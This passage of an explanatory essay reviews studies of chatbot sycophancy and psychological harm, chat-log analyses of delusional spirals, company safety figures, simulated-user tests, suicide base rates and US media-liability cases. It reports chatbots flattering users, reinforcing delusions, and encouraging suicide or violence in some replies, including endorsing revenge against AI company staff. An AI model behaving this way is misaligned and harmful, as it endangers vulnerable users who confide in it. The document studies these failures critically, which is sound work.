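Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether such a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favor. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided alone. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it.

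The chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome had expected it to drive them further apart. A version told to be even more agreeable brought them together less, but still didn't drive them apart compared with people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think users got useful information from the replies and discounted the flattery.

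*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports less reassuring results. People who discussed a real quarrel of their own with an agreeable chatbot felt surer afterward that they had been right, and were less willing to repair the relationship, than people who talked to a less agreeable one. Another 804 people read a made-up dilemma and a fixed reply. Agreeable replies affected them in the same ways but more strongly, raising ratings of being right by about 2 points, compared with 1 in the live chats.

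Agreement can therefore influence people without a conversation. But the fixed reply still had to be about the reader's dilemma, and a printed book can match a particular reader's view of his own quarrel only by luck. The two studies of people who read and people who chatted also used different conflicts, so the larger effect on readers doesn't show that reading has more influence than chatting.

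The apparent conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann comes largely from what each study compared. The experiments on quarrels compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, while the main result on decisions compared a chatbot with no chatbot. In both, a more agreeable chatbot left people closer to their original view. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore be worse than a better-designed one and still be no worse than having no chatbot.

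The reassuring half of that may not apply to someone in despair. Someone choosing investments can learn something from a one-sided answer and discount the rest, but someone who already believes that nobody would miss him may not discount a reply that agrees. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with the AI made choices converge less among people who used AI less than weekly, which may mean that discounting a one-sided answer takes experience. A chatbot could also harm a user who was already considering suicide merely by leaving his view unchanged when a friend would have challenged it.

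An AI's agreement might also affect a user's other relationships. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, and two of them also included one that challenged the user. As the title states, repeated agreement from an AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less satisfying. An isolated user affected this way might turn away from the people best placed to notice that he was in danger, even if no single reply persuaded him of anything.

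### From opinions to self-harm

None of these experiments measured anything close to suicide or violence. A participant whose opinion about housing shifts by a few points loses nothing and can change his mind again the next day. People also don't always do what they say they intend to do. The parents who said they were more likely to vaccinate their children didn't report more vaccinations afterwards, whichever material they had seen.

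Some of the outcomes were real acts, however. People gave up money for the books they had chosen, and in the 2026 study of expert persuaders, an AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. These results show that text conversations can change behavior as well as survey answers, but not that they can overcome the much stronger reasons people have not to harm themselves.

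Most participants were paid volunteers from the general public, and none of the studies specifically recruited people in crisis. A 14-year-old, or someone who is depressed or psychotic, might be much easier to influence than the average adult, or might be affected by different things. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing.

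The conversations were also short. If a chatbot strongly reflects a user's mood, the feedback model predicts little effect in the first few exchanges and a large one after many, so a nine-minute experiment could miss most of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. This is a good reason to expect smaller effects in politics, but it doesn't apply to companion apps, whose users may come back every day for months without anyone paying them.

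Researchers cannot ethically assign people to a chatbot that might encourage them to harm themselves, and more money or larger samples would not solve this problem. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible. Researchers could instead give people in distress either a supportive conversation or a supportive text of the same length, with clinicians on hand, and measure who feels better and who asks for help. This would test the effect of responsiveness on the relevant people and subject, although a chatbot's power to comfort someone may not equal its power to harm them.

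## What records of real conversations with chatbots show

Some people have had the kind of conversation that researchers can't ethically stage, and a few have shared the transcripts. The most detailed study of such transcripts is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, in which Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people.

### Whose conversations they were

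All 19 logs came from users, or their relatives, who said that a chatbot had caused psychological harm. Some answered a public call for volunteers. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so all 19 contained them. About half the users thought they had made a scientific discovery, such as a way to travel faster than light. One user believed that AI was conscious, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that its employees therefore had to die. That person died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

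A sample like this can show what happens when conversations go badly, but not how often they do. It is also skewed, since one person supplied 31% of the messages and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is no longer ChatGPT's default model.

There were too many messages for people to label by hand, so Moore and colleagues defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply the definitions. When people labeled a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched theirs 78% of the time. Two researchers then read every message the model had marked as a user expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages the model had missed.

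### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The table shows what the chatbots did after those messages. The rows overlap because a chatbot could both acknowledge someone's pain and discourage the act.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

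Moore and colleagues' figures imply that chatbots neither discouraged nor encouraged the act after at least a third of the suicidal messages and at least half of the violent ones. The researchers did not count how often chatbots ignored a message.

One passage in the paper reports that the chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but the introduction and a chart put the figure at a third. The online summary by Moore and colleagues also gives 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement, so the 17% is almost certainly the discouragement figure, misplaced. The chatbots encouraged violence after about 28 of the 82 messages and discouraged it after about 14.

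Even the correct figure is uncertain, because the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on Gemini's labels for the replies. In the test sample, Gemini labeled ten replies as encouraging violence, and human readers agreed on only three. At that rate, only eight or nine of the 28 replies would have encouraged violence, or about a tenth of the 82. That may be too low, since the label is probably more often right for a reply that comes straight after a threat than for one picked from anywhere in the logs. Gemini's labels for discouraging violence were equally unreliable in the test, so the chatbots may have discouraged it even less often than the table shows.

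The violent messages also came from few people. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, and only three sent five or more suicidal ones. The one-third rate therefore describes replies to a handful of troubled people, and chatbots might respond quite differently to other users' threats.

The logs do show that a chatbot can join in with a user's particular delusion. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he thought it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and endorsed revenge if he still wanted it afterward. The reply shows why such messages are hard to label, since it endorsed revenge but told him to try something else first.

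### Sycophancy and the feedback loop

Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots affirmed the user in 65% of messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. But the sycophancy category is broad enough to include restating what the user had said, which a good counselor also does. Human readers also often disagreed with Gemini about which messages exaggerated the user's importance.

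Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Jared Moore, the study's lead author, told Stanford University (2026) that chatbots' resulting enthusiasm can destabilize a user who is "primed for delusion". The chatbot presents the user's idea in a positive light and dismisses evidence against it. The user and the chatbot reinforce each other only if these replies make the user surer of the idea and lead them to state it more strongly, which gives the chatbot a stronger claim to agree with.

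Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure how users and chatbots influence each other, using logs from 19 people from the same project. They labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then compared a statistical model in which the chatbot only echoed the user with one in which each influenced the other. The two-way model fit the logs much better, by far more than chance could explain.

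A delusional message from the user at first influenced the chatbot about four and a half times as strongly as the chatbot influenced the user. But the user's influence faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's was stronger. Averaged over the logs, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which was equivalent to tripling the odds that its next reply would endorse a delusion.

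Once these chatbots had endorsed an idea, they tended to keep endorsing it, so they could bring a user back to a belief that had begun to fade. This weakens the objection that a chatbot only mirrors its user, because a chatbot that did so would drop a delusion as soon as the user did.

However, Mehta and colleagues do not call this proof of causation. Their method tests whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones, which they could do without influencing them. For example, a user who was becoming ill for other reasons could steer the conversation toward stranger subjects, and the chatbot's replies might reflect the change slightly before the user stated it explicitly. The labeling could also create some of the pattern. The model that labeled each message saw the three messages before it, so it might have been more likely to label a user's message delusional if it followed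 a delusional reply.

Even if the influence is real, the logs can't show that a better reply would have prevented the harm. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. They studied delusions, not suicidal thoughts, which agreement may affect differently.

Affection may also have kept people talking. In Moore and colleagues' logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. But a user who is already absorbed is likely both to flirt and to keep talking, so the affection may not have caused the longer conversations.

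In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from users and the rest from people close to them. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the belief. Four accounts described deaths by suicide, and five described harm to other people.

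Most of the harm in the dated accounts began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations and admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The timing fits the idea that sycophancy or memory made things worse, but Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT was also gaining users. People may also have been more likely to report recent events. Both collections recruited through the same support group and may include some of the same people, so they are not independent.

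### What companies have reported

Only the companies can see conversations that nobody has complained about. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had recently reported. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap.

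OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and that a detector finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 180 people, fewer than half of them correctly. A detector can also miss people who use euphemisms or don't mention their plans. OpenAI gave no comparison with people who don't use ChatGPT, so the 0.15% figure doesn't establish whether ChatGPT users are more likely to be suicidal than other people.

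OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards for conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a test using difficult conversations, 91% of the updated model's replies met the standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what a chatbot should say.

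Safeguards have been particularly weak in long conversations. In 2025 OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described work to keep them reliable in such conversations and to let ChatGPT respond properly when someone mentions suicide in one chat and later starts another. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. The notes are a form of personalization meant to protect the user. Safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long test conversations and by 39% in tests that ran across several conversations. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The update also had no new estimate of how many users were at risk.

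Two news reports suggest that safeguards work less well in practice. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on failures in a system meant to warn parents when a teenager is at risk.

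*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to estimate a trend for American users of all chatbots. It estimates that people sought support about suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimated failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33%, although the number of failures rose.

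The direction of the estimate is more believable than its numbers. Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, since Google, for example, had published nothing comparable for Gemini. They also took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests of deliberately difficult conversations, which OpenAI says don't represent ordinary use, so the true number of failures may be much lower. The estimate is still a useful warning against judging chatbots' danger by counting news stories. One database of AI incidents had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which on its own would suggest that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

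### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can also have one AI system play a person in distress and see how another responds. Nobody gets hurt, and they can test every chatbot with the same simulated user.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. The simulated users grew steadily worse over each conversation, following stages that clinicians use to describe how such conditions develop. Four language models replied to them, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 53% of replies as helpful, 10% as neutral and 37% as harmful.

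The 37% depends heavily on the judge, which did not see the earlier conversation. It might therefore fault a reply that makes sense after ten careful ones, or approve a kind reply without knowing it was the tenth to avoid mentioning a helpline. Models from the same family also wrote the scenarios, supplied some of the replies and graded them, so they may miss the same problems.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested the companion app Replika. They created nine characters who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, or who belonged to the "incel" community, an often misogynistic group of men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. A clinical psychologist helped to choose the descriptions, and Google's Gemini played the characters. Each character got to know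 Replika in a friendly chat before raising riskier subjects.

Replika gave 1,674 replies, of which 15.2% were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when characters with an eating disorder talked about ways to make up for eating, 56.2% when those with PTSD discussed alcohol or drugs, and 31.2% when the incel character described violent fantasies. These higher rates are based on few replies, because each scenario stopped after 15 turns. Replika mostly expressed curiosity and care, and hardly ever disapproval. In its harmful replies, it often went along with whatever the character said, which is also the most common complaint about the chatbots in the real logs.

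Simulations can measure how a user's state shapes a chatbot's reply, but not how the reply affects a person. A simulated user despairs after a cold answer because a language model predicted that he would, and in the study based on real cases, the simulated users were going to get worse whatever the chatbot wrote. Simulations also can't show how often such conversations happen. The 15.2% is a share of replies to characters designed to be at risk, and most of Replika's actual conversations are probably very different. The tests are best suited to comparing products, or two versions of one product, because the same simulated user can talk to both.

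### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence of benefit is a randomized trial that Moore and colleagues describe. American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used an AI chatbot built for therapy or went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more among those who used the chatbot. Random assignment makes the trial stronger evidence of causation than anything in the chat logs. But a comparison with people on a waiting list can't separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effect of getting any attention at all, and fewer symptoms don't necessarily mean fewer suicides. A chatbot built for therapy may also behave very differently from ChatGPT or a companion app.

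Some users say that a chatbot kept them from suicide. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), which Moore and colleagues cite, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (about 3%) said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

Those 30 accounts are sincere and reflect knowledge of people's own lives that statistics can't capture, but they need the same scrutiny as the reports of harm. The survey had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without any intervention, so these users' thoughts might have passed without Replika. The survey also reached current users, so it missed people who had left Replika because it made them feel worse and anyone who had died. The Human Line Project's reports have the opposite bias, since people who feel that a chatbot saved them have no reason to contact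 a support group for people harmed by chatbots.

In Moore and colleagues' sample of conversations that went badly, the chatbots still discouraged self-harm or pointed users to help after more than half of the suicidal messages. Talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, and an imperfect reply may be better than none for someone who would otherwise tell nobody. But a chatbot could leave people worse off if they confide in it instead of in another person.

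### How many users would die anyway

More than a billion people now use AI, and about 9 in every 100,000 people in the world die by suicide each year. If a billion users had the same risk as everyone else, and chatbots had no effect on them at all, the expected number of deaths would be

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 a year,

or about 1,700 a week. The real figure could be higher or lower, since users differ from the world's population in age, wealth and nationality, but it would still be very large.

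Some of these people would have talked to a chatbot about suicide. If one in 20 had, that would be 4,500 deaths a year. If a tenth of those people had received a reply encouraging it, 450 families a year could find such a transcript on a dead relative's phone, even though in this example no reply changed what anyone did. Both fractions are only illustrative, but the example shows that we would expect to see many terrible cases even if chatbots never caused a suicide.

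We would expect the same list if chatbots caused many deaths. If they raised users' suicide rate by 5%, another 4,500 people would die each year worldwide, or about 87 a week, and few of those deaths would be recognizable as extra. If chatbots lowered the rate by 5%, they would save 4,500 lives a year, but newspapers would still report the deaths that followed chatbot use and couldn't identify the people who had been saved. Case reports supply the number of known deaths after chatbot use. To find out whether the rate has risen, researchers also need to know how many people used chatbots in the same way and how many of those people would have died without chatbots.

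For this reason, Morrin and colleagues treat their 185 accounts as an early warning, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what caused it. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full assessment must subtract any harm that chatbots prevent.

The base rate concerns general causation, but a single transcript may still be good evidence about what caused one death. For example, it might show someone deciding to call a friend and then changing his mind after the chatbot's reply.

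### People in distress who seek out chatbots

Even a reliable death rate for chatbot users would be hard to interpret, because people may turn to chatbots when they are already in trouble. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American adults had used a chatbot for mental health. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A chatbot is free, available at any hour and won't call an ambulance, so suicidal people have reasons to choose it regardless of how it then affects them.

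A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 1% of the population is in severe distress, with a yearly suicide risk of 400 per 100,000, while everyone else has a risk of 5 per 100,000. The overall rate is then about 9. Now suppose that a companion app attracts lonely people, so that 5% of its users are in severe distress. Their rate would be

0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 5 ≈ 25 per 100,000,

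almost three times the normal rate, even if the app had no effect. That would pass the doubling of risk that some courts look for. Selection can also hide harm. If people who use a chatbot for work are healthier than average, they could have a low suicide rate even though the chatbot had killed some of them.

The best population studies of news and songs avoid this problem by comparing the periods before and after a dated event. ChatGPT use grew gradually and for many reasons, so researchers have no equally clear date for such a comparison.

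Several designs could do better. The most direct is to recruit people before they start using a chatbot, measure their distress, and follow them for years. Morrin and colleagues call for studies of this kind. But even a study of 100,000 ordinary people would include only about nine suicides a year, so it would have to measure suicidal thoughts or attempts, or concentrate on people at high risk.

A company could also test safeguards in a randomized trial. Moore and colleagues suggest having trained crisis workers join a conversation when software detects danger. Suppose a company had a million users at the high risk in the example above, and offered this to a random half while the rest kept the existing safeguards. Without the change, about 2,000 people in each half would die over a year. If the crisis workers prevented a tenth of the deaths in their half, the difference would be about 200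 deaths, roughly three times what chance would typically produce. The company would need to match its users to death records, which raises serious privacy problems. The trial would show only whether one design was safer than another, not whether users would be better off with no chatbot.

Existing logs could provide a similar test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two people who write almost the same message can get different replies by chance. With enough conversations, researchers could compare what happened to people who got a good reply with what happened to people who got a bad one. This would come closer than any study so far to isolating the effect of the words. It would be most reliable for first replies, because later ones depend on what the user has written since. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline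 cases with independent researchers, but this test would also need records of conversations that ended well.

Researchers could use age limits to compare using a chatbot with not using one. Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. People just below and just above that age are mostly similar, so if a gap in self-harm between them appeared only after the change, it could be an effect of the app. But other things also change at 18, some teenagers lie about their age, and others would move to another chatbot. Any effect would also be small in national figures, because most people of either age don't use the app.

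## Court cases over songs, books and games, and over people who urged suicide

Courts have to decide who is legally responsible for a death without waiting for better studies. Their judgments can be read as case reports, because each side has had a chance to challenge the other's account and the judge has to give reasons. But many of the best-known cases ended before a court heard evidence, and a publisher can win because the law protects its speech, even if that speech helped cause the harm.

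### The song that addressed "you"

John McCollum's family alleged that Ozzy Osbourne had a "special relationship" with his fans, and cited the way his songs addressed the listener as "you". They also alleged that Osbourne and CBS Records knew that many of these fans were struggling with alienation, confusion or drugs.

Justice Croskey, who wrote the appeal court's opinion in 1988, first considered the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. It protects music as well as political argument, but not incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Croskey held that, under this test, Osbourne's songs would lose protection only if he had intended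 them to bring about listeners' imminent suicide and they were likely to do so.

Croskey found neither. None of the lyrics contained an instruction to do anything at a particular time, and when McCollum died he was listening to a different record from the one containing the song his family objected to most. If the songs presented suicide as an acceptable way out of an unendurable life, Osbourne was free to express that view. Croskey added that no rational person would mistake lyrics for literal commands.

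That last argument doesn't address the family's claim that McCollum had not responded rationally. Croskey's better answer was that the speaker must have specifically intended the suicide, so an unreasonable reaction isn't enough. The incitement test depends on the speaker's aim and the likely result, so a family could prove that a song was a but-for cause of a death and still lose. Singing to "you" on a record that anyone can buy also isn't evidence that the singer intended anything toward one listener.

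Croskey then held that the family would have lost even without the First Amendment, because the defendants owed McCollum no duty of care. California courts decide whether a duty exists by weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was, and how a duty would burden the community. Croskey required "a very high degree of foreseeability" because a duty would restrict artistic expression, so this second ground also depends partly on free speech.

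The defendants fell far short of that standard. They had made the recordings years earlier and, in Croskey's view, had no reason to anticipate McCollum's suicide. Croskey found no "real time" urging and no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". A conversation with a chatbot comes much closer to that kind of interaction.

The family also relied on a California statute against aiding or encouraging suicide. Croskey held that the statute required specific intent to cause McCollum's death and direct participation in bringing it about. Selling records to the public while knowing that some buyers were fragile met neither requirement.

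### The live radio contest

Croskey was distinguishing Osbourne's records from a radio broadcast in an earlier case that McCollum's family had cited. *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (Mosk, 1975) describes a contest that the Los Angeles station KHJ ran in July 1970. A disc jockey drove around in a conspicuous red car while the station kept announcing where he was going, and the first listener to find him and meet some condition won cash. Two teenagers in separate cars missed the prize at one stop and raced each other to the next at up to 80 miles an hour, hearing another announcement of his destination on the way. One of them then forced a third car off the road, killing its driver. A jury awarded the driver's family $300,000 against the station and one of the teenagers, and the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict against the station.

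KHJ argued that it was entitled to assume that other people would drive carefully. Mosk replied that the contest had created the danger of reckless driving by young contestants, so their recklessness could not excuse the station. The disc jockey had testified that he noticed cars following him from stop to stop. Mosk also distinguished failing to help someone, which usually creates liability only if there is a special relationship, from making that person's position worse, as KHJ had done by creating the risk. He briefly rejected the free-speech defense, saying that the First Amendment doesn't allow people to inflict physical injury just because they do it with words.

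The contest was live, but it had little of the "dynamic interaction" that Croskey mentioned. KHJ had 48% of the area's teenage radio audience, and all of those listeners heard the same announcements. The station updated the announcements as the disc jockey moved, not in response to anything the two drivers said or did. The harm was foreseeable mainly because the contest rewarded whoever arrived first, and a printed timetable of the disc jockey's stops might have caused a similar race.

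The case is also an imperfect guide to lawsuits over suicide. The man who died had not entered the contest or chosen to listen to it. The teenagers were careless, but neither had decided to kill anyone, so their conduct was much less likely to count as an intervening act than a deliberate suicide would be.

### More songs, a magazine and a mushroom guide

Hauprich's *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* describes another family's suit against Osbourne over the song at the center of the McCollum case. In *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), the parents alleged that a subliminal message had incited their teenage son to kill himself. The federal judge found no such message. He also held that the music was not directed at any particular person or group and that nothing showed it was meant to produce suicides. He decided the case entirely on free-speech grounds.

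A Texas family sued the rapper Tupac Shakur after a man who had been listening to his album shot a police officer. The family argued that the music was aimed at a violent subculture, but the court thought this group was far too large for the incitement test. Although the court decided the case on free speech, it also commented on causation. According to Hauprich, it considered a more likely explanation for the killing, that the gunman was driving a stolen car and wanted to avoid arrest.

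A Nevada court fully examined causation in 1990, when the British band Judas Priest went on trial. Two young men had made a suicide pact after listening to the band's music for hours. One died that night, and the other survived with severe injuries but died about three years later. Their families blamed a hidden two-word command in one song. The judge had already ruled that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages, since a listener can't consider and reject words he doesn't know he is hearing. After the trial, he found that the words were audible but were an accidental combination of sounds. He also found that the families had not proved that the words caused the deaths. The research presented to him did not show that subliminal messages can lead to such acts, and other facts about the men's lives could explain what they did.

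The band therefore lost its free-speech defense but won on the evidence. The families had to prove the effect of a hidden command, and the judge did not decide whether the openly audible music had contributed to the men's despair.

In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned a jury verdict for the family of a 14-year-old boy who died after trying a dangerous practice described in a magazine article. The court accepted the magazine's free-speech defense because the article, which repeatedly warned readers not to try the practice, did not meet the incitement test. The court did not need to find that the boy would have done the same thing without the article.

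*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) shows even more clearly that words can cause an injury without making their publisher liable. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes how two people needed liver transplants after picking and eating mushrooms that a printed guide identified as safe. The link between the words and the injury was very direct, since the readers wanted accurate information and trusted what they read. The publisher still won, because the court held that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

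Tone, who writes for FIRE, approves of the result, arguing that authors would avoid useful subjects if they had to pay for every reader's injury. This is a good reason to limit liability, but it does not make the guide any less a cause of the injury.

### The publisher that admitted its intent

The Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) is the best-known case in which a book's publisher lost its free-speech defense. In 1993, James Perry murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired him, hoping to inherit the boy's trust fund. More than a year before the murders, Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from its publisher, Paladin, and he followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

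To get a ruling on free speech alone, Paladin conceded, for that stage of the case only, that it had marketed the book to attract criminals, had intended them to use it to commit murder, and had assisted Perry. The trial judge decided that the incitement test still protected the book.

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling. It held that the incitement test protects people who advocate lawbreaking in the abstract, but not people who intentionally help someone commit a crime. The long gap between the book's sale and the murders was no defense for Paladin, because the requirement that a crime be imminent applies only to advocacy. The court thought a jury could infer the necessary intent from the book's declared purpose, its promotion of murder, its marketing and its lack of any believable lawful use, even without the concession.

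The book's style also counted against Paladin. The book addressed the reader as "you", gave him orders, and reassured him whenever he might hesitate. The court said the instructions were so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present". McCollum's family had made a similar point about Osbourne's use of "you", but his lyrics gave no instructions and nobody had evidence that he wanted a listener to die.

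Yet *Hit Man* sold about 13,000 copies, all with the same text, and Paladin had no other known contact with Perry. The author could guess when a would-be killer might have doubts but could not detect them in a particular reader. So a publisher can be liable for a fixed text, even without interacting with readers, if it meant to help people commit crimes.

The judges kept the exception narrow. They thought that makers of films, songs and news reports would almost never intend anyone to copy the crimes they portrayed. They also assumed that a publisher would not be liable for an ordinary instruction manual just because it could foresee misuse. The ruling is therefore of little help to a family that accuses a company only of negligence.

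Paladin settled just before the 1999 trial, agreeing to pay several million dollars and stop selling the book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of ‘Hit Man’ Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*. A lawyer on Paladin's side suggested that its insurers feared facing a jury so soon after the Columbine school shooting. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* adds that an Oregon court later let a similar suit over an attempted murder proceed. Paladin had not repeated its concession there, but the judge found its intent clear from the book and its marketing. Paladin settled that case too.

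The ruling also leaves open how much the book contributed. Perry might have carried out the murders without it, perhaps less competently. His victims' relatives didn't have to prove that the book was a but-for cause of the murders, because someone who knowingly assists a crime can be liable even if the criminal could have managed alone. Their success depended on the publisher's assistance and intent.

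### Games and interactivity

Families suing game companies have argued that rulings about books and films shouldn't apply to a medium the user controls. In an early case, Sheila Watters alleged that her son had become so absorbed in the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* that he could not separate fantasy from reality, and that this led to his suicide. A federal appeals court rejected her claim in 1990. It feared that the only way to keep the game from every "mentally fragile" person would be to stop selling it, as Tone recounts.

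The argument about interactivity was more explicit in *Wilson v. Midway Games, Incorporated*, which the US District Court for the District of Connecticut decided in 2002. A friend had killed Andrea Wilson's 13-year-old son. She alleged that the friend was addicted to the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* and believed he was one of its characters. She also argued in her complaint that games differ from films and music in one significant way, because the player can control a character or even take on its identity.

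Wilson wanted the court to treat the game as a defective product. Courts had refused to treat the ideas in books and films as products, but Wilson argued that virtual-reality technology merges the ideas with the device that delivers them. The judge accepted that interactivity was the "something more" that set the game apart from a film, but thought the images on the screen were still the essence of the supposed product, whether the viewer controlled them or only watched. She compared the change from film to games with the earlier arrival of film. She dismissed the product claim and held that the First Amendment barred the claims for emotional distress.

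The ruling is about what legally counts as a product. It is not evidence of whether playing affects people more than watching, because the judge assumed Wilson's account was true and heard no experts.

Other courts considered interactivity when they reviewed laws that kept violent games from minors. In *American Amusement Machine Association, et al. v. Teri Kendrick, et al.* (Posner, 2001), game manufacturers challenged an Indianapolis ordinance of this kind. Judge Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, ruled against the city. He argued that all literature is interactive, and that better literature is more interactive because it draws readers into the story and makes them identify with its characters.

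Posner used "interactive" to describe a story that draws the reader in. By the test that Robson and Meskin prefer, even an absorbing novel is not interactive, because the reader can't change what happens. Posner's argument still counts against the assumption that readers are passive, but it doesn't show that taking part in a story makes no difference.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law restricting the sale and rental of violent games to minors, and ruled that games have the same constitutional protection as books, films and music, according to the Entertainment Software Association (2024), the trade body that won the case. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, treated interactivity as nothing new, because children had been making choices that determined the plot of printed adventure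 stories since at least 1969. He also found that the research linked violent games only to small effects, no larger than those of other media.

Those adventure books are a better comparison than Posner's novels because the reader's choices change the story, but the author has still written every possible page in advance. The law review article *It's All Fun and Games Until Someone Gets Hurt* criticizes the majority for examining interactivity only superficially and suggests future games could require courts to reconsider the issue.

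Justice Samuel Alito had made a similar point in the case itself, in an opinion that Chief Justice John Roberts joined. He agreed that the California law was invalid, but because it was too vague. He thought the majority was too quick to assume that games are like books. Reading about a murder in *Crime and Punishment*, he argued, may be very different from seeing, hearing and perhaps feeling oneself commit a realistic one. His concern was control and realism, and neither he nor Scalia was considering a medium that could reply to what someone said about his own life.

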